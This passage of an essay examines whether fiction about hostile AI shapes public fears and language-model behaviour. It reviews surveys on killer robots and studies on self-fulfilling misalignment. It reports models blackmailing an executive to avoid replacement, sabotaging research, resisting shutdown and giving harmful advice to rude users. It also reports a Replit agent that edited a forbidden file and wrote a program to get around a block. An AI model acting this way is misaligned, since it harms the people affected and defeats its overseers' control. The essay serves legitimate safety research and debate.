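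The wording made little or no difference. The evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including the question of whether people might lose control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other. The result is also relevant to Hermann's worry that people who think of AI as a creature stop asking who is behind it. One version of a passage on recommendation systems described the systems as influencing what people buy, and the other described companies as using the systems to do this. Readers of the two versions held developers about equally responsible when AI caused harm.

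Hou and colleagues also checked whether a single sitting could change anyone's views at all. They gave another 97 people articles about catastrophic risks from AI, one of which compared its power to that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards, these readers had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The factor for safety testing was 37, meaning that the results were about 37 times more probable if views had changed than if they had not. The factor for the effect on society was over 147,000.

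The second result is more reliable because participants answered the same question about society before and after reading the articles. The questions about safety testing were different each time, so some of that change may come from the questions. Surprisingly, the articles did not clearly change beliefs about losing control of AI. The evidence was too weak to show whether they had any effect, perhaps because the group was small.

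An explicit argument about danger can therefore change some opinions within an hour. None of these experimenters showed a film about hostile AI or followed viewers for longer than a few weeks. Cultivation theory is about the effects of years of viewing, so the weak results are stronger evidence against a quick effect than against the theory.

### Familiar ideas and frightening ones

The *Scary Robots* survey shows which ideas about AI the British public had come across by 2019. Cave and colleagues asked people whether they had heard each of the eight hopes and fears in the media or in conversation, how they felt about it and whether they thought it was likely to come true. The table gives some of the answers.

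| Idea | Had heard of it | Concerned | Thought it likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obsolescence | 55% | 51% | 35% |
| Ease | 53% | 13% | 48% |
| Uprising | 44% | 45% | 30% |
| Dominance | 30% | 34% | 42% |
| Alienation | 20% | 51% | 18% |
| Immortality | 19% | 21% | 19% |
| Gratification | 16% | 30% | 18% |
| Inhumanity | 13% | 38% | 12% |

Across the eight ideas, the correlation between familiarity and concern is practically zero (0.03), whereas the best-known ideas should be among the most worrying if hearing about an idea made people afraid of it. Only a fifth of respondents had heard that people might come to prefer AI to human company, but the idea worried as many respondents as losing their jobs did.

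Familiarity correlates much more closely with perceived likelihood, at about 0.8. First-order cultivation would predict this, but people may also hear most about things that are already happening, such as automation. Eight ideas from one survey are too few to decide between these explanations. People evidently didn't judge likelihood by familiarity alone, since fewer had heard of AI strengthening the military than of computers becoming more powerful than humans, yet more thought the military use likely.

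Of the 622 respondents who explained AI as they would to a friend, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction. Six named Steven Spielberg's *A.I. Artificial Intelligence*, about a robot boy who wants his mother to love him, and two named *The Terminator*. Others who mentioned robots may have got the idea from films without saying so.

Newspaper coverage gives a reason to doubt that exposure to these stories directly changes beliefs. British tabloids often put a picture of the Terminator beside harmless news about AI. But people from lower social grades, whom Cave and colleagues expected to see a lot of this coverage, were less likely than others to have heard of the idea of an AI uprising (39 per cent against 47). The survey predates ChatGPT, so its figures are dated.

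### Why the worst is easier to picture

Films may change what people can imagine even if they do not change what people expect. In *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 non-technical university students in Budapest, half in 2021–22, before the release of ChatGPT, and half in 2024–25, after it. They asked each student to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one, and separately to say what they thought would really happen.

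Students easily imagined bad futures, including wars against robots, machine dictatorships and people with nothing left to do. About a third used a film as shorthand, and one simply answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were mostly today's world with better appliances, such as robots that washed the dishes and homes that obeyed spoken commands. Vicsek and Pinter call the difference an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of stories about good futures.

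Three-quarters of the students did not like science fiction, but 50 of the 60 brought it up without prompting. Eight said it had not influenced them, but seven of them referred to it anyway. "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it," another student said. If people can absorb films through jokes and conversation, a survey that counts the films they have watched will miss part of the films' influence. Studies that compare heavy and light viewers may then underestimate the effect, because light viewers have also encountered the same stories.

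Very few students took the films as forecasts. Only two thought science fiction highly realistic, while six thought it entirely unrealistic. Most believed it exaggerated real problems, and they tended to put the worst scenarios 100 or 200 years away. A few reacted against the films' pessimism and became more optimistic about AI. The second group of students relied less on films, because many of them had used ChatGPT or similar programs, and they were more likely to talk about misinformation, unfair decisions and lost jobs.

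The interviews show that films give people material for imagining disaster. They don't show that the films caused the gap, because they included no students who had grown up without them. Disaster may be easier to picture even without the films. Far more people have read Dante's *Inferno* than his *Paradiso*, and one student pointed out that a future in which everyone is happy has less potential for drama.

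Vicsek and Pinter worry about the political consequences. People who can picture AI only as a better dishwasher may leave it to companies to decide what AI is for. Those who regard every danger as science fiction may dismiss a real one because it sounds like a film. To counter this, they recommend *backcasting*, in which a group agrees on a future it wants and then works backwards to the steps that would lead there.

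### Killer robots in politics and the news

In 2013 a group of non-governmental organisations launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. Opponents accused it of exploiting science fiction to frighten people. Gregory McNeal, a law professor writing in *Forbes*, said Human Rights Watch, one of the organisations behind the campaign, used "scare tactics" that simplified complex legal and technical questions.

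Charli Carpenter tested the accusation that year and reported the result on Duck of Minerva, a blog about world politics. In a YouGov survey of 1,000 Americans, half answered a question about "autonomous weapons" and half answered one about "killer robots". A similar question referred to either robotic weapons or "lethal robots". The more lurid wording had almost no effect. With 500 people in each group, chance alone could easily produce a difference of up to six percentage points, so the survey could have missed a small effect. But most respondents opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 per cent strongly opposed them, so the label cannot explain the opposition.

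openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter* reports that opposition to autonomous weapons was highest among the well educated, the well informed and the military, who seem unlikely to have learned about war from the cinema. In the 2018 study, few people mentioned science fiction when explaining their views. They more often gave moral or tactical reasons for keeping the decision to kill in human hands.

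For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus*, Carpenter (2016) interviewed leading campaigners and attended their events. The interviews suggested that campaigners had chosen the label mainly to attract the media, which it did. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, Carpenter wrote that most of the comparisons with films came from journalists and bloggers. But the campaigners used films too. In 2014 the campaign's website published a post called "Robocop Hits the Right Messages".

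Films can also make disagreements easier to discuss. Carpenter noticed that jokes about science fiction eased tension in debates over matters of life and death. But a reader of the *Duck of Minerva* post objected that the label might make the issue sound silly and help those who wanted to belittle it. Carpenter replied that the survey found little effect in that direction either.

News organisations like the comparison because everybody recognises it. Obozintsev's thesis on how the media present AI cites the CNN headline "Robots: Our New Overlords" as an example of alarmist coverage. Participants' comments in that research suggested that killer robots from entertainment helped them understand AI. This seems to conflict with Carpenter's results, but the topics differ. People may draw on films when they have to explain AI in general, whereas a specific question about who should decide to kill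 gives them something else to think about. In a review of earlier research, Pintér (2026) likewise finds that the influence of science fiction depends heavily on context.

In 2018, a House of Lords committee warned that many hopes and fears about AI were "out of kilter with reality". Cave and colleagues, who quote the warning, fear that exaggerated alarm could stop people from adopting useful systems, such as better medical diagnosis, or lead to bad regulation. The committee's warning was reasonable at the time, when no AI system could have attacked a stranger's software project during a test. But exaggerated fears don't have to come from films, and the warning is not evidence of where the public got its ideas.

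It would also be hard to show that films cause demands for regulation. People may want restrictions because they distrust an army, a company or the technology itself. Someone who blames *The Terminator* for a proposed law has to show that the law's supporters would want something else if they had never heard of the film, and none of the evidence on killer robots shows that.

### Afraid of the machine or of its owners?

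No study described here measures the fear that people will use AI to dominate others separately from the fear that machines will dominate everyone. Most of the questions are about the machines. For example, Hou and colleagues asked whether people might become unable to turn off advanced AI. They also asked who was responsible for harm, but someone can blame a developer for a chatbot that gives the wrong opening hours without fearing the developer's power.

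Other questions do not separate fear of AI itself from fear of the people who use it. An American who opposes autonomous weapons may expect them to malfunction, or may expect a government to use them as intended. The British survey's question about dominance comes closer to measuring the second fear, but it does not mention the people the military might use its weapons against. Jones and Paris studied responses to oppressive rulers, but not to rulers with AI.

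The best clue comes from Cave and colleagues' question about whether people could influence how AI develops, which was not designed to measure fear. Some 62 per cent of respondents disagreed that they could. Asked why, many described companies and governments that would go ahead whatever the public thought. One wrote, "Who is going to ask me?" They were describing something close to domination in Pettit's sense. Their feeling of powerlessness was unrelated to which of the eight ideas they had heard of, which suggests that it came more from their experience of politics and business than from stories about AI.

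Researchers could test directly whether films raise the two fears by randomly assigning people to watch *The Terminator*, *Captain America: The Winter Soldier* or a film without any AI. Afterwards, and again some months later, they would ask each person how likely machines were to take control of people, and how likely a government or company was to use machines to do so. If audiences take Skynet literally, *The Terminator* should raise only the first fear. If they also see it as a story about human power, as many critics do, it should raise the second too.

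## Do AI systems learn hostility from these stories?

The Budapest interviews could not include students who had grown up without films about hostile machines. Researchers can, however, train one language model with text about hostile AI and another without it. Some have done so to test *self-fulfilling misalignment*, the hypothesis that models behave badly partly because their training text describes AI behaving badly.

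### From a plot to an action

To predict text well, a model has to learn how different kinds of characters usually behave. If a passage introduces a calm ship's computer and two astronauts who plan to disconnect it, the computer will probably resist. Post-training then teaches the model to play one character, a helpful assistant, mostly in ordinary conversations.

This assistant might face a situation like the one in Anthropic's blackmail tests, in which it handles a company's e-mail and an executive with a secret is about to replace it. The situation resembles many thrillers but few of the assistant's practice conversations, so the model may continue the text as a thriller would, by having the AI threaten the executive. If the e-mail account is real, the threat would reach an actual person.

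*Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment*, a forum post that sets out the hypothesis, suggests only that a model may apply a pattern from fiction to a real situation. The model need not believe that it is in a story to do this.

Models can act out descriptions in their training text. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which a model was trained on text saying that a chatbot called Pangolin answered in German and that a company called Latent made Pangolin. When a prompt told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Something similar happened by accident when Anthropic trained Claude 4. The model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own research rather than from a novel, probably because its training text included the published transcripts.

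Alex Turner, who earlier worked on the mathematics of instrumental convergence, told Transformer that self-fulfilling misalignment was still "pretty hypothetical". Turner finds it suspicious that models misbehave in so many of the ways people predicted online. The predictions may have caused the behaviour, but they may also have been correct, or researchers may find only what they look for. A science fiction writer commenting on the article preferred the explanation that the predictions were correct, arguing that fictional machines resist being switched off because resisting makes sense for them, and that real machines would have the same reason.

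### Raising models on good and bad examples

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the hypothesis by training models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI removed. They trained two more on ordinary text plus about 1 per cent of artificial documents, such as news articles, textbook chapters and film summaries, in which an AI faced a high-stakes decision. The AI acted badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

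The researchers then gave the models 4,174 two-choice questions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. The artificial documents covered situations from the first group of questions below, but not from the second. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful answer before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions the documents covered | Questions from a textbook |
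|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on ordinary text scored close to the 50 per cent expected from random choice, so it showed little preference between good and bad conduct. Adding bad examples made little difference, and none on the textbook questions, while adding good examples had a large effect on both groups of questions.

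The second row is the best evidence that existing text about AI does some harm. But the filter removed much more than fiction. It rejected any document that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet, but also any that mentioned OpenAI, large language models or "transformer", the name of a common type of AI program. It also rejected documents that combined a word like "robot" with one like "kills" or "dangerous". Among the rejected documents was a news report about a public meeting on military ethics. The fall from 45 to 31 per cent is the effect of removing all this text together, so how much of it was due to the novels and films is unknown.

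Tice and colleagues also tried fiction as a remedy. They added 5,219 public-domain stories, totaling 881 million tokens, rewritten to include a good AI. One was a *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The stories helped much less than the documents about high-stakes decisions. The researchers suggest this may be because most of the text in novels is about scenery and other characters, or because small models cannot apply what they learn from such stories to a decision about a successor AI. The decision documents also resembled the test much more closely.

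All four main models then received the same post-training, which narrowed the gap between the model trained on ordinary text and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI. When the researchers also instructed the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the first still chose the harmful answer 34 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent for the second.

Unexpectedly, the model trained on bad examples behaved better after post-training than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suspect that a model which has seen plenty of bad conduct learns more easily what to avoid. This result counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis, in which every additional story about a wicked robot makes models a little worse. Bad examples did have a lasting effect, however, in some versions of the experiment where the models read them late in training.

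The models were small and chose between two written answers, and the researchers had the resources to train each one only once. The good examples also did not protect the models against later bad training. When the researchers trained them further on harmful medical advice, for instance, all of them began to give alarming answers on unrelated subjects.

Pretraining can also teach a model good values without stories. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) added short first-person comments to about a tenth of the training documents, each judging the preceding text against a written set of values. In moral dilemmas about AI, models trained on these comments from the start chose the risky option less often than models trained on them only near the end. The advantage grew from about 4 percentage points in a smaller model to 19 in a model with 3 billion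 parameters. But Tice and colleagues found that late additions worked nearly as well as early ones, so the best time to teach a model values is still uncertain.

### Why did Claude blackmail people?

Anthropic had a more practical reason to study the question, since its own models had been among those that resorted to blackmail. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three hypotheses:

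- The training meant to make Claude helpful and harmless was rewarding bad behaviour by accident.
- Training in other skills was having a harmful side effect.
- Safety training had left gaps, and in unfamiliar situations the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They concluded that the third was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been conversations, but in the blackmail test it worked alone and used software tools. In their account, Claude treated the prompt as "the beginning of a dramatic story" and did what an AI in its pretraining text would do.

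If safety training had been rewarding blackmail, more of it should have made the problem worse. The researchers continued such training on a smaller model, and its behaviour improved slightly. This is good evidence against the first hypothesis but weaker evidence against the second, because they used exercises aimed at harmlessness rather than the programming and other tasks that might have had the side effect.

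In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often when it had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently tied good behaviour to a particular character, and was less effective when the name changed. The original blackmail test called its AI Alex, which may have made the Claude models look worse. But the name cannot fully explain the misbehaviour, which was still common when the AI was called Claude.

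### Stories, a constitution and ethical advice

Kutasov and colleagues next tried to change what the model had learned about AI characters. They used a language model to write 14 million tokens of stories about AIs that followed Claude's constitution, a document in which Anthropic describes the values and character it wants Claude to have. The stories did not target blackmail or the other misconduct in the tests. A model trained on them before a short course of ordinary post-training misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them.

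A larger mixture of fiction and documents about the constitution worked better, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. In one set of experiments, the researchers added about 12,000 stories whose AI characters showed good "mental health", for example by setting boundaries or coping with self-criticism. This reduced misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3 compared with the other documents alone. The researchers don't know whether the psychology mattered or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have done as well.

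They had also tried training Claude on situations like those in the tests. About 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave reduced Claude's average rate of misconduct only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and with more examples to about 1 per cent.

In one set of conversations, a human user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule for a reasonable purpose, and the AI gave thoughtful advice. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as about 85 million tokens of examples resembling the tests. The quality of the advice mattered greatly. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, the rate of misconduct was 19 per cent, compared with about 1 per cent when they included it.

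The fall from 65 to 19 per cent and the results for advice come from different tests and different starting models, so the figures do not show exactly how much better advice works than fiction. They do show that a model can unlearn blackmail without stories about virtuous AI, by training on advice conversations in which someone other than the AI is in trouble.

*Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account for the public, reports that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has scored perfectly on the blackmail test. Haiku 4.5's score means less because Anthropic had trained it on situations much like the test. Sonnet 4.5, which had also been trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models.

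### Did Anthropic blame novelists?

Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Claude had "most likely" learned its expectations about AI from science fiction, and offered this as an explanation to investigate. The shorter account does not mention science fiction as a cause. On social media, Anthropic made a stronger claim, saying it believed the source of the blackmail was "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

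Journalists then blamed novelists, though some headlines attributed the claim to Anthropic. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) did so, as did The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026), but The Next Web's subheading stated as fact that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to science fiction. Felton (2026), in *Anthropic Thinks Their Chatbot Chooses Evil*, also named science fiction in the headline.

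The experiments support the narrower conclusion that safety training had gaps, the model fell back on habits from pretraining, and better stories changed some of those habits. They do not identify the text that taught Claude to blackmail. That would have required removing only science fiction from the pretraining data, which the researchers did not do.

*Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* is a critical post on LessWrong. A hyperstition is an idea that helps to make itself true. In the comments, the post's author offers two other explanations for the same results. Claude may have learned from stories about human blackmailers and cast itself as the disgruntled employee, or training on difficult tasks may have given it a weak drive for power. In either case, training on many stories about good AIs could have overwhelmed the original cause. Another commenter, who defended the company, suspected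 that the test itself was partly to blame, because its plot included an affair that served only as material for blackmail and so strongly hinted at what should happen next.

The defender also fairly pointed out that if stories in the pretraining data still affect behaviour after post-training, old stories about bad AIs become a more plausible cause. They are still only one of several possible causes.

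The post is mainly about how seriously Anthropic takes the threat of self-fulfilling misalignment, but the author also objects that the idea shifts responsibility away from the company. Many readers took Anthropic to be blaming science fiction writers and people who warn about AI, and the company did not correct them. The author thinks this pressures critics to keep quiet. The author argues that even if *The Terminator* made models dangerous, the responsibility would lie with a company that trained a model on it and released the result, because the writers could not have known that anyone would use their work this way and Anthropic could have left it out. The company's defender agreed that filtering the text was the laboratories' job. Dario Amodei had himself listed stories of AI rebellion among the possible causes of misalignment in his January essay, so the company already knew of the problem.

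In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) focuses more on the remedy, calling the existing tales "scary bedtime stories" and arguing for giving models better stories.

### The case for not worrying

People who publish warnings about AI have a stake in this argument. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems escape human control, and some readers objected that such scenarios might help bring about what they describe. The worry is plausible, since Tice and colleagues used *AI 2027* as a source for their test questions. The AI Futures Project gives several replies in *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*.

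The first argument is that post-training matters much more than pretraining. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and it seems to share the company's interest in altruism and animal welfare, which few fictional robots do. The argument's proponents expect training on hard problems to matter more and more, and to produce a drive to succeed whatever the models have read. They cite an AI agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told to leave alone. When the company blocked its access, it wrote another program to get around the block and then tried to persuade users to make the change.

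Their second reply concerns an experiment in which Anthropic trained one version of Claude on invented documents claiming that it often cheated on tasks, and another on documents claiming that it never did. The first version cheated more. But the researchers had made these documents far more prominent than a novel would be in a huge body of text, and even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

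They add that one more scenario is a tiny addition to the existing text, and that companies can filter it out of their training data if it turns out to be harmful. They think self-fulfilling misalignment would even be good news, because stories about good AIs should then make models better.

This last prediction has held up well, but the claim about post-training has held up less well, because both Tice and Kutasov found that the effects of earlier training text could survive it. A reader of the AI Futures Project post had anticipated this problem, suggesting that an AI in a situation unlike anything in its post-training may fall back on characters from pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues explain the blackmail the same way. But the Replit agent fits the post's account better than a story about rebellion, since it appeared to be trying only to finish its task.

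### Learning from fictional mistakes

A model trained on a story about a murderous computer can use it as an example of what not to do. Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) used fiction this way in *SciFi-Benchmark*, a Google DeepMind study that aimed to improve robots' behavior. They had a language model recall important decisions made by machines in 824 books, films and other works, and generate better and worse alternatives. This produced 9,056 questions and 53,384 possible answers. One question put the model in HAL's position, with an astronaut outside asking to be let back in.

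Three people judged a small sample of the answers, and the main results cover the 189 on which all three agreed. The fictional machines made acceptable decisions 21.2 per cent of the time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with the human judges on 79.4 per cent of the answers, and on 95.8 per cent when it had a good set of written rules to follow.

The researchers generated many of these rules from the stories themselves, then had a model look for flaws and revise the rules. A rule based on *R.U.R.* forbade a robot to start violence against people except in self-defence, a loophole that the revision process closed. Human-written rules also did well, and a revised version of Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics was among those that reached 95.8 per cent. The longest set, at more than 300,000 characters, helped most when the researchers told the model to confuse good with bad, raising agreement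 from 23.3 to 92.3 per cent.

This is evidence that reading about Skynet does not stop a model from recognising that Skynet was wrong. But in this test Gemini only judged possible actions and did not take them. In the blackmail tests, some models described their plan as ethically doubtful and went ahead. Sermanet and colleagues conclude from their results that an AI with broad abilities would be unlikely to destroy people by simply misunderstanding its orders. That goes too far, since a model can understand what people want and still do something else.

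The study also suggests what models might learn from fictional machines. The researchers had a model label the reasons for bad decisions in 783 works. Misunderstood instructions accounted for 14.8 per cent and cold calculations of overall welfare for 14.6 per cent, compared with 5.1 per cent for self-preservation and 0.3 per cent for strategic advantage. These labels depend on the model's memory, which can be wrong. In the question about Skynet, for example, the model replaced the network's fear for itself with a wish to save the planet. Even so, the machines in these stories seem to go wrong through bad reasoning much more often than through a desire to rule.

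### Machine villains or human beings?

If models learn hostility mainly from machine villains, a company could remove Skynet and HAL from its training text without losing much. Filtering is hopeless, however, if models learn it from human domination in general. The LessWrong author asks whether a company should also delete the Spanish conquest of the Americas, or the history of how horses fared once people no longer needed them. A model that knew nothing about conquest or displacement would also be a poor adviser on how to prevent them.

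The best evidence so far suggests that the human characters in stories matter a great deal. *Story Imprinting (2026)* reports experiments in which researchers trained models on short stories that contained no AI. In some of the stories, a helpful person gives good advice until somebody insults them, and then gives subtly harmful advice in the same friendly tone. After training on 6,000 stories, 100 of which contained this sabotage, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. In one conversation, a model gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then told a rude user to bypass it.

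Models even picked up attitudes that the characters never stated. When characters gave good advice about spreadsheets but their body language showed dislike, a model later chose spreadsheet tasks over emotional support 16 per cent of the time, compared with 66 per cent when the characters seemed to enjoy spreadsheets.

The models were more likely to imitate characters who resembled the assistant. When helpful and dismissive characters had different odd habits, the assistant adopted the helpful character's habit in about 50 per cent of conversations and the dismissive character's in about 10 per cent. Being an AI did not seem to be an important part of this resemblance. In preliminary tests, stories about AI characters had no significantly greater effect than stories about people.

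If the same thing happens in pretraining, the Terminator may be a less harmful influence than a courteous human adviser who betrays a client. HAL, who is polite and helpful for much of *2001*, would be a worse influence than critics or engineers might guess from the number of people he kills. However, the researchers used thousands of very similar artificial stories, and the effects were much weaker in one experiment that mixed the stories with ordinary text.

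*Story Imprinting* describes earlier work by Roger Grosse and colleagues that points in the same direction. They estimated which training documents had most influenced an assistant's statement that it did not want to be shut down. One of the most influential was about a person struggling to survive in the desert.

None of these studies directly compares machine villains with human ones in pretraining. The forum post on fictional training data proposes a first test that needs few resources. A model reads a dramatic or plain description of an AI facing replacement, then either writes a story or predicts what will really happen. If dramatic language led to more misconduct in the predictions, fiction would be shaping what the model expects of real AIs. The test would not show which stories were responsible or what the model itself would do.

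A better experiment would change one feature of a story at a time. Researchers could write thousands of accounts of a subordinate who is about to lose a job and finds a compromising letter. The subordinate would be an office computer in half of them and a human secretary in the other half. Some subordinates would use the letter for blackmail and others would leave it alone, and the text would present the events as either fiction or news. Researchers would train a separate model on each of the eight resulting versions and a ninth on unrelated stories, then give all nine the same post-training and blackmail test.

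If blackmail increased only with the accounts of blackmailing computers, machine villains would be the problem. If the accounts of secretaries had the same effect, models would be learning from human conduct in general. If news reports did as much harm as stories, fiction would not be especially to blame. And if no version made a difference, researchers should look harder at how companies train models to complete tasks. Tice and colleagues needed about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip for each model, so nine models would take about 180,000 hours. Adding the stories only at the end of pretraining would take much less computing, because the models could share the earlier stages.

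The researchers should also test whether each model would help a person dominate others, for instance by searching employees' emails for anyone who had criticised the boss. Blackmail tests cannot measure this, because in them the AI acts against the people in charge. A model trained only on stories about loyal machines might never blackmail its employer but still hand over a list of critics.
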